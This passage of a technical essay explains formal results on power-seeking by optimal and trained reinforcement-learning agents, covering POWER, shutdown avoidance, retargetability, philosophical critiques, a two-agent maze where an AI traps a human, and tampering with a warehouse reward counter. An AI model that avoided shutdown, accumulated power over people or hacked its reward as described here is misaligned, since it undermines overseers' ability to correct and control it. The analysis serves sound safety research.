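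The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state T, which it can never leave. The left side has an entrance and two further states, L₁ and L₂. The agent can stay in L₁ indefinitely, but from L₂ it must go back to L₁ at the next step. The right side also has an entrance and two further states, R₁ and R₂, but the agent can stay in either of them indefinitely.

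An agent in T has one possible visit distribution, with 1/(1−γ) visits to T. An agent in L₁ has two, since it can stay there or alternate with L₂. An agent in R₁ has three, since it can stay there, alternate with R₂, or move to R₂ and stay. Alternating between R₁ and R₂ is never strictly better than staying in the better of the two. Options like this, which no reward makes uniquely optimal, can be left out when applying the theorems.

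### How POWER is defined

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw reward functions R from some distribution and average how well an optimal agent would do from a state s. If V*_R(s, γ) is the highest return that any policy can earn from s, then

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the remaining return to a per-step value. For example, if every reward is 1, the return is 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the first reward leaves γ/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 1. As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches the average of the best reward available at the next step, and as γ approaches 1, it approaches the average of the best long-run reward per step.

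If the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the three states in the example have the following POWER:

- T: 1/2 at every γ
- R₁: 2/3 at every γ
- L₁: (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

The expected value of one draw is 1/2, and the expected value of the larger of two draws is 2/3. An agent in T has no choice. An agent in R₁ can move to the better of two states and stay there. An agent in L₁ can also move to the better of two states on the next step, but if that state is L₂, it can be there only every other step. The POWER of L₁ therefore falls from 2/3 when γ = 0 to 7/12, or about 0.58, when γ = 1, so a longer horizon doesn't always raise POWER.

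An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, uses a fixed number of steps, n, instead of a discount factor. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues give an example where its value depends on whether n is even or odd, so empowerment has no long-horizon limit there, whereas POWER does.

### What "most reward functions" means

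POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the distribution contains only the reward that gives 1 in T and 0 elsewhere, T has the highest POWER of any state. A claim that agents tend to seek POWER therefore needs some way of counting reward functions.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of numbers but changes which state gets which number, and the set of all its permutations is the reward function's orbit. "Going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, right is strictly better under at least as many members as left is. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case.

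"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech because it includes an even split. For example, a reward function might assign 1 to one of the eight states and 0 to the others. For γ between 0 and 1, three of its eight permutations make going right optimal, three make going left optimal, and the other two put the 1 in the start state or in T. This even split satisfies the definition.

The definition also gives every permutation the same weight, though Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the result holds as a statement about probabilities without any need to count permutations.

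### The permutation argument

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. It applies to L₁ and R₁ because R₁'s options include a copy of L₁'s. If we relabel L₁ as R₁ and L₂ as R₂, staying in L₁ becomes staying in R₁, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. From R₁, the agent can also move to R₂ and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

Now suppose that some reward function makes L₁ worth more than R₁. Swap the rewards of L₁ and R₁, and those of L₂ and R₂. After the swap:

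- R₁ is worth at least as much as L₁ was before, because it has copies of all L₁'s options.
- L₁ is worth at most as much as R₁ was before, because its options correspond to only some of R₁'s.

R₁ is therefore worth more than L₁ after the swap, so every reward that favours L₁ has a partner that favours R₁. No two rewards share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. The rewards that favour L₁ therefore can't outnumber the others in any orbit. The same swap works for the averages in POWER.

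Proposition 6.9 applies this argument to actions. One action "seeks more POWER" than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. If the options after going right contain an exact copy of those after going left, then for most rewards, going right seeks at least as much POWER as going left and is at least as likely to be optimal.

Both propositions hold for all γ from 0 to 1 because the copied options visit corresponding states at the same times, so their returns match at every γ. But the strict versions, where the side with fewer options can't win or tie in every orbit, need γ to be strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, an agent at the start compares only the rewards of the two entrances. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, left and right are then equally likely to be optimal, no matter how many options lie beyond each entrance.

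### Which results need average reward

An exact copy has to match step by step, so one extra step on one side can break the match. Average reward avoids this problem because it depends only on how often each state occurs in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these long-run frequencies recurrent state distributions, and their remaining results compare sets of them.

| Result | Discount factor | What the environment needs | What holds for most rewards |
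|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | every γ from 0 to 1 | one state's options include an exact copy of another's | the state with more options has at least as much POWER |
| Proposition 6.9 | every γ from 0 to 1 | the same for two actions, and no other action leads to the same states | the action with more options seeks POWER and tends to be optimal |
| Proposition 6.12 | γ = 1 | a copy of the long-run frequencies only | the state with more long-run options has at least as much POWER |
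| Theorem 6.13 | average reward | a copy of the long-run frequencies, with no states shared with other long-run options | optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set |
| Corollary 6.14 | average reward | at least one other state that the agent can reach and stay in | optimal policies tend not to end up in any one given state |

Corollary 6.14 supports the paper's claim about shutdown. MDPs often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and an agent that survives can usually settle in many other states, so for most rewards it is average-optimal to settle elsewhere. Because an agent can't leave a terminal state, settling elsewhere means never entering it. In *Pac-Man*, for example, average-optimal policies for most rewards on the game's states avoid immediately being caught by a ghost, even though most of these rewards don't resemble the game's score.

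The conclusion is weaker for states that the agent can leave. For example, a robot could idle forever in the middle of a room. Most rewards make it average-optimal not to stay in that exact spot, but the robot may still pass through it on the way elsewhere. Theorem 6.13 is also limited because irregular randomness in the environment can prevent two sets of long-run frequencies from matching exactly.

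The original paper shows only that at least half of an orbit favours the larger set. Turner proves in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the fraction grows with the number of copies. In the eight-state example, the agent can stay in T, L₁, R₁ or R₂, and avoiding T is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. Turner suggests that perhaps only one in a million rewards makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

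### A fork between shutdown and many alternatives

These theorems don't establish how quickly the tendency appears as γ rises. A small calculation, which isn't from the paper, gives the answer in one case. An agent can either shut down immediately and permanently or enter a corridor. After one step in the corridor, it chooses one of N final states and stays there forever. Every state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1.

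Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply here, because no route through the corridor is an exact copy of shutting down. An agent that shuts down receives the same reward at every step from then on, but an agent that avoids shutdown receives the corridor's reward first and then a different reward. If the agent could also stay in the corridor, staying there would be an exact copy of shutting down, and the proposition would apply at every γ.

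Let U be the reward for being shut down, C the corridor's reward and M the highest of the N final rewards. On a per-step scale, shutting down is worth U and avoiding shutdown is worth (1−γ)C + γM. The second number always lies between 0 and 1. A uniform draw U falls below any number x in that range with probability x, so the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is just the expected value of (1−γ)C + γM:

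share = (1−γ)/2 + γN/(N+1)

At γ = 0, avoiding shutdown is optimal for a share of 0.5 of reward functions, however many final states there are, because the agent compares only the rewards of the next step. At γ = 1, the share is N/(N+1), because shutting down is optimal only if its reward is the highest of N+1 draws. For N = 99, the share is 0.94 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 1. For N = 2, the share for which shutdown is optimal is (3−γ)/6, which matches the probability that Turner gives for one branch against two.

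If the corridor takes k steps instead of one, γᵏ replaces γ in the formula:

| γ | Effective horizon | N = 2, one step | N = 99, one step | N = 99, ten steps | N = 99, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

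The share starts to rise noticeably when the effective horizon is about as long as the corridor. Similarly, the warehouse exploit becomes optimal only when the horizon is long enough for its set-up. Once the horizon is ten times the length of the corridor, the share is close to its maximum. The number of final states determines that maximum. With only one final state, the share is 0.5 at every discount factor.

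### From γ = 1 to γ near 1

Real training objectives usually have γ below 1, so it matters whether the results for γ = 1 carry over. They do for POWER, which Turner and colleagues prove is Lipschitz continuous in γ, meaning that it can't change faster than some fixed rate. So if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at every γ close enough to 1, although the result doesn't establish how close γ must be.

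The paper leaves the matching claim about optimality to future work. In the fork with uniform rewards, the claim is true, because the share changes smoothly all the way to γ = 1. But it can fail for the permutations of a single reward. Suppose the corridor takes one step and leads to only one final state. Give a reward of −1 to one of the four states (start, shutdown, corridor and final) and 0 to the other three. The optimal choices are:

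| State with reward −1 | Under average reward | For γ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | tie | tie |
| Shutdown | avoid shutdown | avoid shutdown |
| Corridor | tie | shut down |
| Final | shut down | shut down |

Under average reward, the count is one to one, as Corollary 6.14 allows. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, even 0.999999, the count is two to one in favor of shutting down. This is because passing through the corridor incurs a one-time loss, which lowers the discounted return but not the long-run average. Such a reversal requires a tie in average reward. Without ties, the policy with the highest average reward is also optimal under discounting once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the reward function.

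Turner also states in the thesis that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Turner infers this from Lipschitz continuity, which isn't sufficient, because a Lipschitz function of γ can change sign infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The claim does hold when the distribution contains finitely many reward functions, for the same reason that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. Turner conjectures the corresponding statement about how likely policies are to be optimal.

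### What could grow stronger as γ rises

The claim that far-sightedness strengthens power-seeking can mean that the theorems cover more environments, that the difference in POWER is larger, or that a larger share of rewards makes POWER-seeking optimal. These don't always happen together.

The theorems cover more environments at γ = 1 because they then require only a match in long-run behaviour. Optimal policies can still tend to seek power at lower discount factors, even where the theorems don't apply. In the fork with 99 final states, for example, 94% of rewards favour avoiding shutdown at γ = 0.9, although none of the paper's optimality results applies there.

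As γ approaches one, the difference in POWER between two states can stay constant, shrink or grow. In the eight-state example, R₁ has 1/6 more POWER than T at every γ. L₁'s lead over T shrinks from 1/6 to 1/12, while R₁'s lead over L₁ grows from 0 to 1/12. In the one-step fork with 99 final states, an agent in the corridor has a POWER of 0.99, against 0.5 for one that has shut down. The difference is 0.49 even at γ = 0, where entering the corridor is optimal for only half of all reward functions.

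With a longer corridor, the difference does grow with γ. Turner proves that when the agent has no choice for several steps, its POWER is a weighted average of the expected reward and its POWER after the delay. The weight on later POWER is γ raised to the number of steps. For a ten-step corridor to 99 final states, POWER at the entrance exceeds POWER after shutdown by 0.19 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.45 at γ = 0.99.

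In environments where the agent can undo its moves, the difference in POWER between states instead disappears as γ approaches 1. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Turner's thesis proves that if every state can eventually reach every other, all states have equal POWER at γ = 1. With no discounting, the agent loses nothing by starting in a worse state, because it can always move to a better one. Large differences in POWER at γ near 1 therefore depend on irreversible changes such as shutdown, or on changes that take a very long time to undo.

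The share of reward functions that favor the branch with more options also doesn't have to keep rising as γ approaches 1. Suppose one branch of a fork offers a choice of 99 states for a single step, and all of them then lead to the same final state. The other branch takes just as long to reach its own final state but offers no choice. With independent uniform rewards, the two branches are equally likely to be optimal at γ = 0 and at γ = 1, but the branch with the choice is more likely to be optimal at every discount factor in between.

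Which of two actions seeks more POWER can change with γ. Turner gives an example where one action leads to a state with more choices at the next step and another leads to a state with more long-run options. The first seeks more POWER when γ is near 0, and the second does when γ is near 1. At γ = 1, no action can raise the agent's expected POWER. The agent can only keep its long-run options or lose some of them, so seeking power in this limit just means keeping them.

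### When seeking POWER isn't optimal

The warehouse exploit shows that reward hacking can reduce an agent's power. The agent can end up packing parcels forever, idling forever, letting a rigged counter run or standing by a jammed scanner. If each outcome had an independent uniform reward, the agent's POWER at γ = 1 would be 0.8 while all four were still available. Once the agent rigged the counter or jammed the scanner, its POWER would fall to 0.5. The exploit that becomes optimal for the proxy above γ = 0.933 therefore reduces POWER. The theorems still hold, because they describe most rewards and the proxy is one of the exceptions.

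Avoiding shutdown, however, can be optimal even when the reward is correct. If the warehouse agent could be switched off and received no reward afterward, preventing shutdown would be optimal under both the true reward and the proxy, at every discount factor.

Seeking POWER can also delay an agent unnecessarily. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north, which leaves three places where it could settle, or north-east, which leaves only two of those three. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to 2/3. But for two thirds of rewards, the best place is one of the two available from the north-east, so going north-east is optimal because going north first would only delay the agent. Going north is optimal for the remaining third.

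In the example, γ = 1 means the limit of discounted optimal policies as γ approaches 1. Under average reward, the detour would not lower the average, and going north would be among the optimal choices for every reward function.

The shape of the reward distribution also matters. Turner describes an environment where one action seeks more POWER at every γ above 0, but the other action is more likely to be optimal when γ is 0.12 and rewards are skewed towards high values. To show that agents tend to seek POWER, one therefore needs a separate proof about optimality, as in Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13.

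### Measuring POWER in a maze

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems cover only one agent, and they say it is not yet formally clear when POWER-seeking takes power away from others. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) examined this question using software that Gladstone AI later released as POWERplay. They extended POWER to two agents and calculated it for every position in a 31-cell maze.

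With a single agent and γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, where the agent has the most choices for its next move. At high discount factors, it was highest near the centre of the maze, from which the agent can reach every cell fairly quickly. Harris and Suo describe this as POWER becoming more concentrated, but the pattern concerns relative differences. An agent in the maze can always retrace its steps, so at γ = 0.99 the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01.

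In the two-agent experiments, one agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learns an optimal policy for each of many reward functions. The AI agent then learns an optimal policy against each of these policies, which are held fixed to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. The two agents' rewards are independent. Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER at every combination of positions and correlated the two. A negative correlation means that positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

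| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents can occupy the same cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases. A longer horizon made it less negative when the agents could pass through each other and made no difference when they couldn't. The effect of physical blocking changed with the horizon. At γ = 0.1, both agents had less POWER when they stood next to each other, because each restricted the other's next move. This shared disadvantage made their interests slightly less opposed. At γ = 0.99, the AI agent had the most POWER in positions from which it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

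Harris and Suo report that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they don't show the data. Such a threshold would fit the rest of the theory, since blocking a corridor takes a few steps to set up and then keeps its value.

Part of the conflict between the agents comes from how Harris and Suo assigned rewards. Every combination of the two agents' positions had its own random reward, so each time the AI agent moved, the human agent faced a different set of rewards. The agents could therefore affect each other even when they couldn't block each other. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, and they suggest testing sparser rewards and looking for other abrupt changes at high discount factors.

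## How far do the power-seeking theorems reach beyond optimal policies?

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe. The theorems give every permutation of a reward equal weight, and most of them require γ = 1. Few real agents meet any of these conditions. Later work has greatly relaxed the assumption of optimality, and the others less so. Philosophers have questioned whether even the relaxed results support predictions of dangerous behaviour.

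### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when superhuman. But they expect their main conclusions to generalise, because researchers aim to improve policies towards optimality.

However, an agent's limits can reverse which action seeks more power. In an example from the paper's appendix, going left leads to two final states that any agent can easily reach. Going right leads to three, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that can't find the rare actions has a POWER of only 1/2 on the right, so it seeks power by going left.

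*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition. It treats decision-making as a procedure with an adjustable input, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation turns every input that favours A into one that favours B. Then at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. If n different permutations do this and no two ever produce the same input, at least n times as many members favour B. The proof is the earlier pairing argument, with n partners for each input instead of one.

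In their simplified version of *Pac-Man*, the player ends up caught by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that maximises utility survives under four of them, and so does an agent that minimises it. A Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to survive than die under four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under two assignments and survives half the time under the other four. (The paper's caption counts four clear preferences for survival here too, but its own numbers show two preferences and four ties.)

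Even an agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the number of outcomes that involve survival and doesn't require a particular motive. It does require competence, since bringing about a randomly chosen outcome is much harder than taking random actions.

If an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* gets a reward for staying in the initial state, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the designers move that reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores very well learns to reach it. An algorithm that can't leave the first room under any reward isn't retargetable to outcomes outside it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable agents will therefore tend to seek power.

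### Where the horizon comes back in

The retargetability theorem contains no discount factor, but its predictions still depend on how far ahead the chosen outcomes lie. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down the ladder at once. A procedure that is retargetable over its first action, such as a myopic agent with a separate reward for each action, tends to die because four of its five options lead to death. If the procedure is instead retargetable over what appears on the screen 1,000 steps later, it tends to survive and leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside that room.

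Turner and Tadepalli describe three cases that seem less worrying: agents that are retargetable only over actions, agents whose goals match human interests, and agents that aren't retargetable at all.

The outcomes can also be discounted visit counts, which reintroduce γ. For many ways of choosing among such outcomes, the theorem requires the larger set to contain copies of the smaller one, as in Proposition 6.9. It therefore still doesn't cover the earlier fork between shutdown and a corridor to 99 final states when γ is below 1, even if the agent is Boltzmann-rational rather than optimal, because the two branches reach their final states after different delays.

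The other assumptions about the environment have been harder to remove. The general theorem doesn't require a finite environment, and the *Montezuma's Revenge* analysis uses rewards for observations instead of states. But Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

### Goals that fit the training data

A trained agent also may not pursue its reward at all, a problem Turner himself raised in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the point as follows: reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. A theorem about which rewards make survival optimal therefore doesn't establish what a training process will produce.

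Retargetability partly avoids this problem by treating reward as an input to training and the agent's behaviour as the output. But applying it to future agents still requires showing that different rewards would produce suitably different behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli think different rewards would instil different internal goals, though they label this part of their argument speculation.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume instead that the agent learns a goal, expressed as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent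 ignored it and ran to the end. The training reward was correct, so this kind of failure doesn't require a misspecified reward.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume that training selects a compatible goal at random, that all rewards are non-negative and that the agent can't return to any state from training. They also assume that γ is high enough for the discounted number of visits to at least one other state to exceed 1. If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these n states, which the agent can visit repeatedly.

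To see how γ affects the result, suppose the agent can walk down a long row of rooms and stay in any of them. It reaches room j after j steps, and if it stays there, its discounted visits to that room total γʲ⁻¹/(1−γ).

| γ | Effective horizon | Rooms that pass the test | Guaranteed share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 99.8% |

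A longer horizon makes this guarantee much stronger, but mainly because this model gives the shutdown reward only once, while the agent can collect a room's reward on every later step. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the shutdown state gives its reward forever. With that convention, only the first room would match shutdown step for step, and the same argument would guarantee only 50% at every γ below 1.

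The assumption of non-negative rewards also matters. If every step of operation gives a reward of −1 and shutdown gives 0, shutting down immediately is optimal at any γ above 0. Adding a constant to make these rewards non-negative wouldn't preserve the optimal policy, because the task can end.

One step in the proof seems to need a stronger assumption. Krakovna and Kramar permute the rewards of states that the agent didn't visit in training and assume the result is still a compatible goal. This assumption holds if no action leads from the training states to the permuted ones, as with separate levels of a game. Otherwise, the agent might have chosen differently in training under the new goal.

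Suppose the warehouse agent always packed parcels in training, with γ = 0.95. A goal that gives 1 for packing, 2 for the first rigging step and 0 for a rigged counter is compatible with that behavior, because packing has a return of 20 and rigging only 2. Swapping the last two rewards raises the return for rigging to 23.95, so packing is no longer optimal and the new goal isn't compatible. At γ = 0.9 the new goal would be compatible, because packing would still have the higher return. A longer horizon can thus strengthen the shutdown argument while also ruling out some of the goals counted in it.

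### Designers don't choose rewards at random

Turner and colleagues concede that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", which makes it hard to justify weighting all permutations equally. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but the permutation argument provides no evidence for it.

Suppose designers want an agent to shut down in the fork with a ten-step corridor and 99 final states. Their reward achieves this nine times out of ten and is otherwise no better than independent uniform draws. The agent then avoids shutdown in 6.7% of cases at γ = 0.9 and 9.4% at γ = 0.99. If the designers succeed only half the time, the figures are 34% and 47%. In this example, the designers' success rate affects shutdown avoidance more than the tenfold increase in horizon does.

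The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection, which he calls designer neutrality, more generally in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they need to exercise some judgement. One of his examples is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise an undiscounted total. If the region where humans live has a low weight, the agent will strip it of resources, but designers could give it a high weight so that the agent moves resources into it instead.

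Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorems support a weaker conclusion than the argument for catastrophe needs. Something can be useful for many goals even if agents are unlikely to pursue it, and agents can pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says some theorems concern only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is far from permanently disempowering humanity.

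He adds three challenges. The models include agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but represent their thinking with simple reinforcement learning. Some of the threats may have easy technical fixes. The models also leave out moral understanding and motivation, although existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

Retargetability partly answers the complaint about simple models, since it concerns how choices respond to inputs, not the reasoning in between. It doesn't answer the complaint about morality, because an agent that would refuse to disempower people under every parameter setting couldn't be retargeted to disempowering them. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly exclude such agents.

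Thorstad grants that the work of Turner and colleagues is mathematically more sophisticated than earlier models. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, which narrows his disagreement with them. None of his five challenges depends on the discount factor γ. A longer horizon makes lasting power more useful, but he asks whether an agent's other values would stop it from seeking that power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he extends the criticism beyond the formal theorems and concludes that no leading defence establishes a strong enough tendency to seek power.

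Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has asked how agents will tend to behave if we assume little about their designers. As Thorstad reports the results, they will tend to preserve their options, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow accepts these tendencies but doesn't include power-seeking among them. The disagreement partly depends on what "power" means, since preserving options counts as seeking POWER in many of Turner and colleagues' examples. The argument as Thorstad describes it doesn't rely on a particular discount factor. But preserving options or goals helps an agent only if it cares about what happens later, so a fully myopic agent has no reason to do either.

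### Power over final outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case that artificial agents will seek power, without using MDPs. He objects that the earlier theorems assume a particular kind of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, and particular kinds of environment. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and only the final outcome has utility.

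Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by assuming that all permutations of a utility function are equally likely, that every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

How strongly this predicts behaviour depends on what "wider" means:

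- If one choice offers every distribution that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to take it.
- If the first choice also lets the agent move a little in every direction from anything the second offers, it will almost certainly take the first.
- If the first choice only contains a relabelled copy of the second, plus something extra, the agent is at least as likely to take it, but not necessarily more likely.

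Survival often fits the first case, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is valuable. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. He also proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another choice lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one prefers the first choice, with an expected utility of 1 against 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, with 0.25 against 0.11. Without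 knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict the choice.

Tarsney therefore expects the results to be most useful for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. He expects them to be less useful in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable options. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

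Tarsney's argument needs no discount factor, but it assumes a far-sighted agent because only the end of the tree matters. An agent that cared only about its first step would gain nothing from better options later. If we knew that an agent was myopic, we would have substantial information about its goals, which his conditions assume we lack.

### Do reward errors resemble random draws?

Counting rewards gives at least a rough idea of what to expect from a misspecified reward if its errors loosely resemble a random permutation. Designers may know what they want in familiar situations but never think about most others. A learned reward function still assigns numbers to those other situations, and the numbers may be close to arbitrary. Krakovna and Kramar describe a similar case, in which behaviour in training is held fixed and rewards vary elsewhere.

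But even random errors have to be large enough to outweigh the true reward. Suppose the designers want the agent to shut down, so the true reward is 1 per step after shutdown and 0 elsewhere. The proxy adds an independent error to every state, drawn uniformly between 0 and e. In the fork with a ten-step corridor and 99 final states, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal for the proxy is as follows:

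| Largest possible error, e | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Errors only, no true reward | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The last row repeats the shares from the original fork. If no error exceeds the true reward for shutting down, the agent shuts down at every horizon. With larger errors, a longer horizon makes a considerable difference because it gives the agent time to reach whichever of the 99 states has the largest error.

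Many real errors also have a systematic cause. The warehouse counter, for example, overvalues one specific kind of tampering. At γ = 1, randomly permuting the proxy's rewards for packing, idling, letting a rigged counter run and standing by a jammed scanner would make rigging the counter optimal only a quarter of the time. With the actual proxy, rigging the counter is always optimal, even though it reduces the agent's POWER.

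A systematic error can also encourage power-seeking more than a random one would. Marklund and colleagues studied one such error, treating means as ends, which adds reward to states from which the agent could achieve a lot. If such a state also keeps many options open, the proxy directly rewards the agent for holding power, and counting permutations would underestimate the danger.

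## When does a shorter horizon prevent reward hacking, and what does it cost?

An agent with a discount factor below 0.933 does not tamper with the warehouse counter, because the exploit takes ten steps to raise the proxy reward. The agent also rejects any legitimate plan whose rewards have the same timing. Suppose it could spend ten steps installing a second packing line and then pack two parcels per step forever. The counter would not change for ten steps and would then rise by 2 per step, as it does under the exploit. The two plans have the same proxy return at every discount factor, so any γ that rules out the exploit also rules out installing the second line.

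If the designers judge outcomes at γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 100 to them, the packing line 180.9 and the exploit 0. Making the agent plan at γ = 0.9 gains them 100 if the available ten-step plan is the exploit, and loses them 80.9 if it is the packing line. If they can't tell which it is, the shorter horizon has the higher expected value only if they put the probability of an exploit above about 45%.

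### The most a shorter horizon can cost

Let γ be the discount factor that matters to the designers and γₚ a lower one that the agent plans with. Assume for now that the reward is correct and lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, bound the cost by comparing the weights that the two discount factors put on each step. Replacing γ with γₚ lowers the weight on step t from γᵗ to γₚᵗ, so the return of any fixed policy falls by at most

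Σₜ (γᵗ − γₚᵗ) · Rmax = [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γₚ)] · Rmax = (γ−γₚ)/((1−γ)(1−γₚ)) · Rmax

The regret is at most the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the maximum reward. Measuring the best policy for γ at γₚ instead lowers its return by at most this amount. The policy the agent chooses does at least as well at γₚ, and measuring it at γ cannot lower its return, because no reward is negative.

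For γₚ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 90 times the maximum reward, and the highest conceivable return is 100 times. Halving the effective horizon can reduce the return by up to half of that highest value.

The loss from skipping the packing line, 80.9, is well below the limit of 180 (Rmax is 2 there), but the loss in other problems can come much closer to the limit. For example, an agent might choose between one option that gives a reward of 1 for seven steps and then nothing, and another that gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a slightly higher return, 5.2 against 4.8, so the agent chooses it. Evaluated at 0.99, that option returns 6.8 against 93.2, a loss of 86.4 where the limit is 90 (Rmax is 1 here).

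How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the environment. If its actions don't affect later states, it loses nothing by planning at γ = 0. Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify several properties of the environment that limit the loss when the agent's model is accurate, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Some concern only the reward function and others only the transitions.

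### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

If an agent has an accurate model and a correct reward, planning with a lower discount factor can save computing time but can't increase its return, and may reduce it. Jiang and colleagues show that a lower discount factor can help when the agent estimates the transition probabilities from data and plans as if those estimates were exact. The agent can then earn a higher return, even when that return is measured with the designers' discount factor γ.

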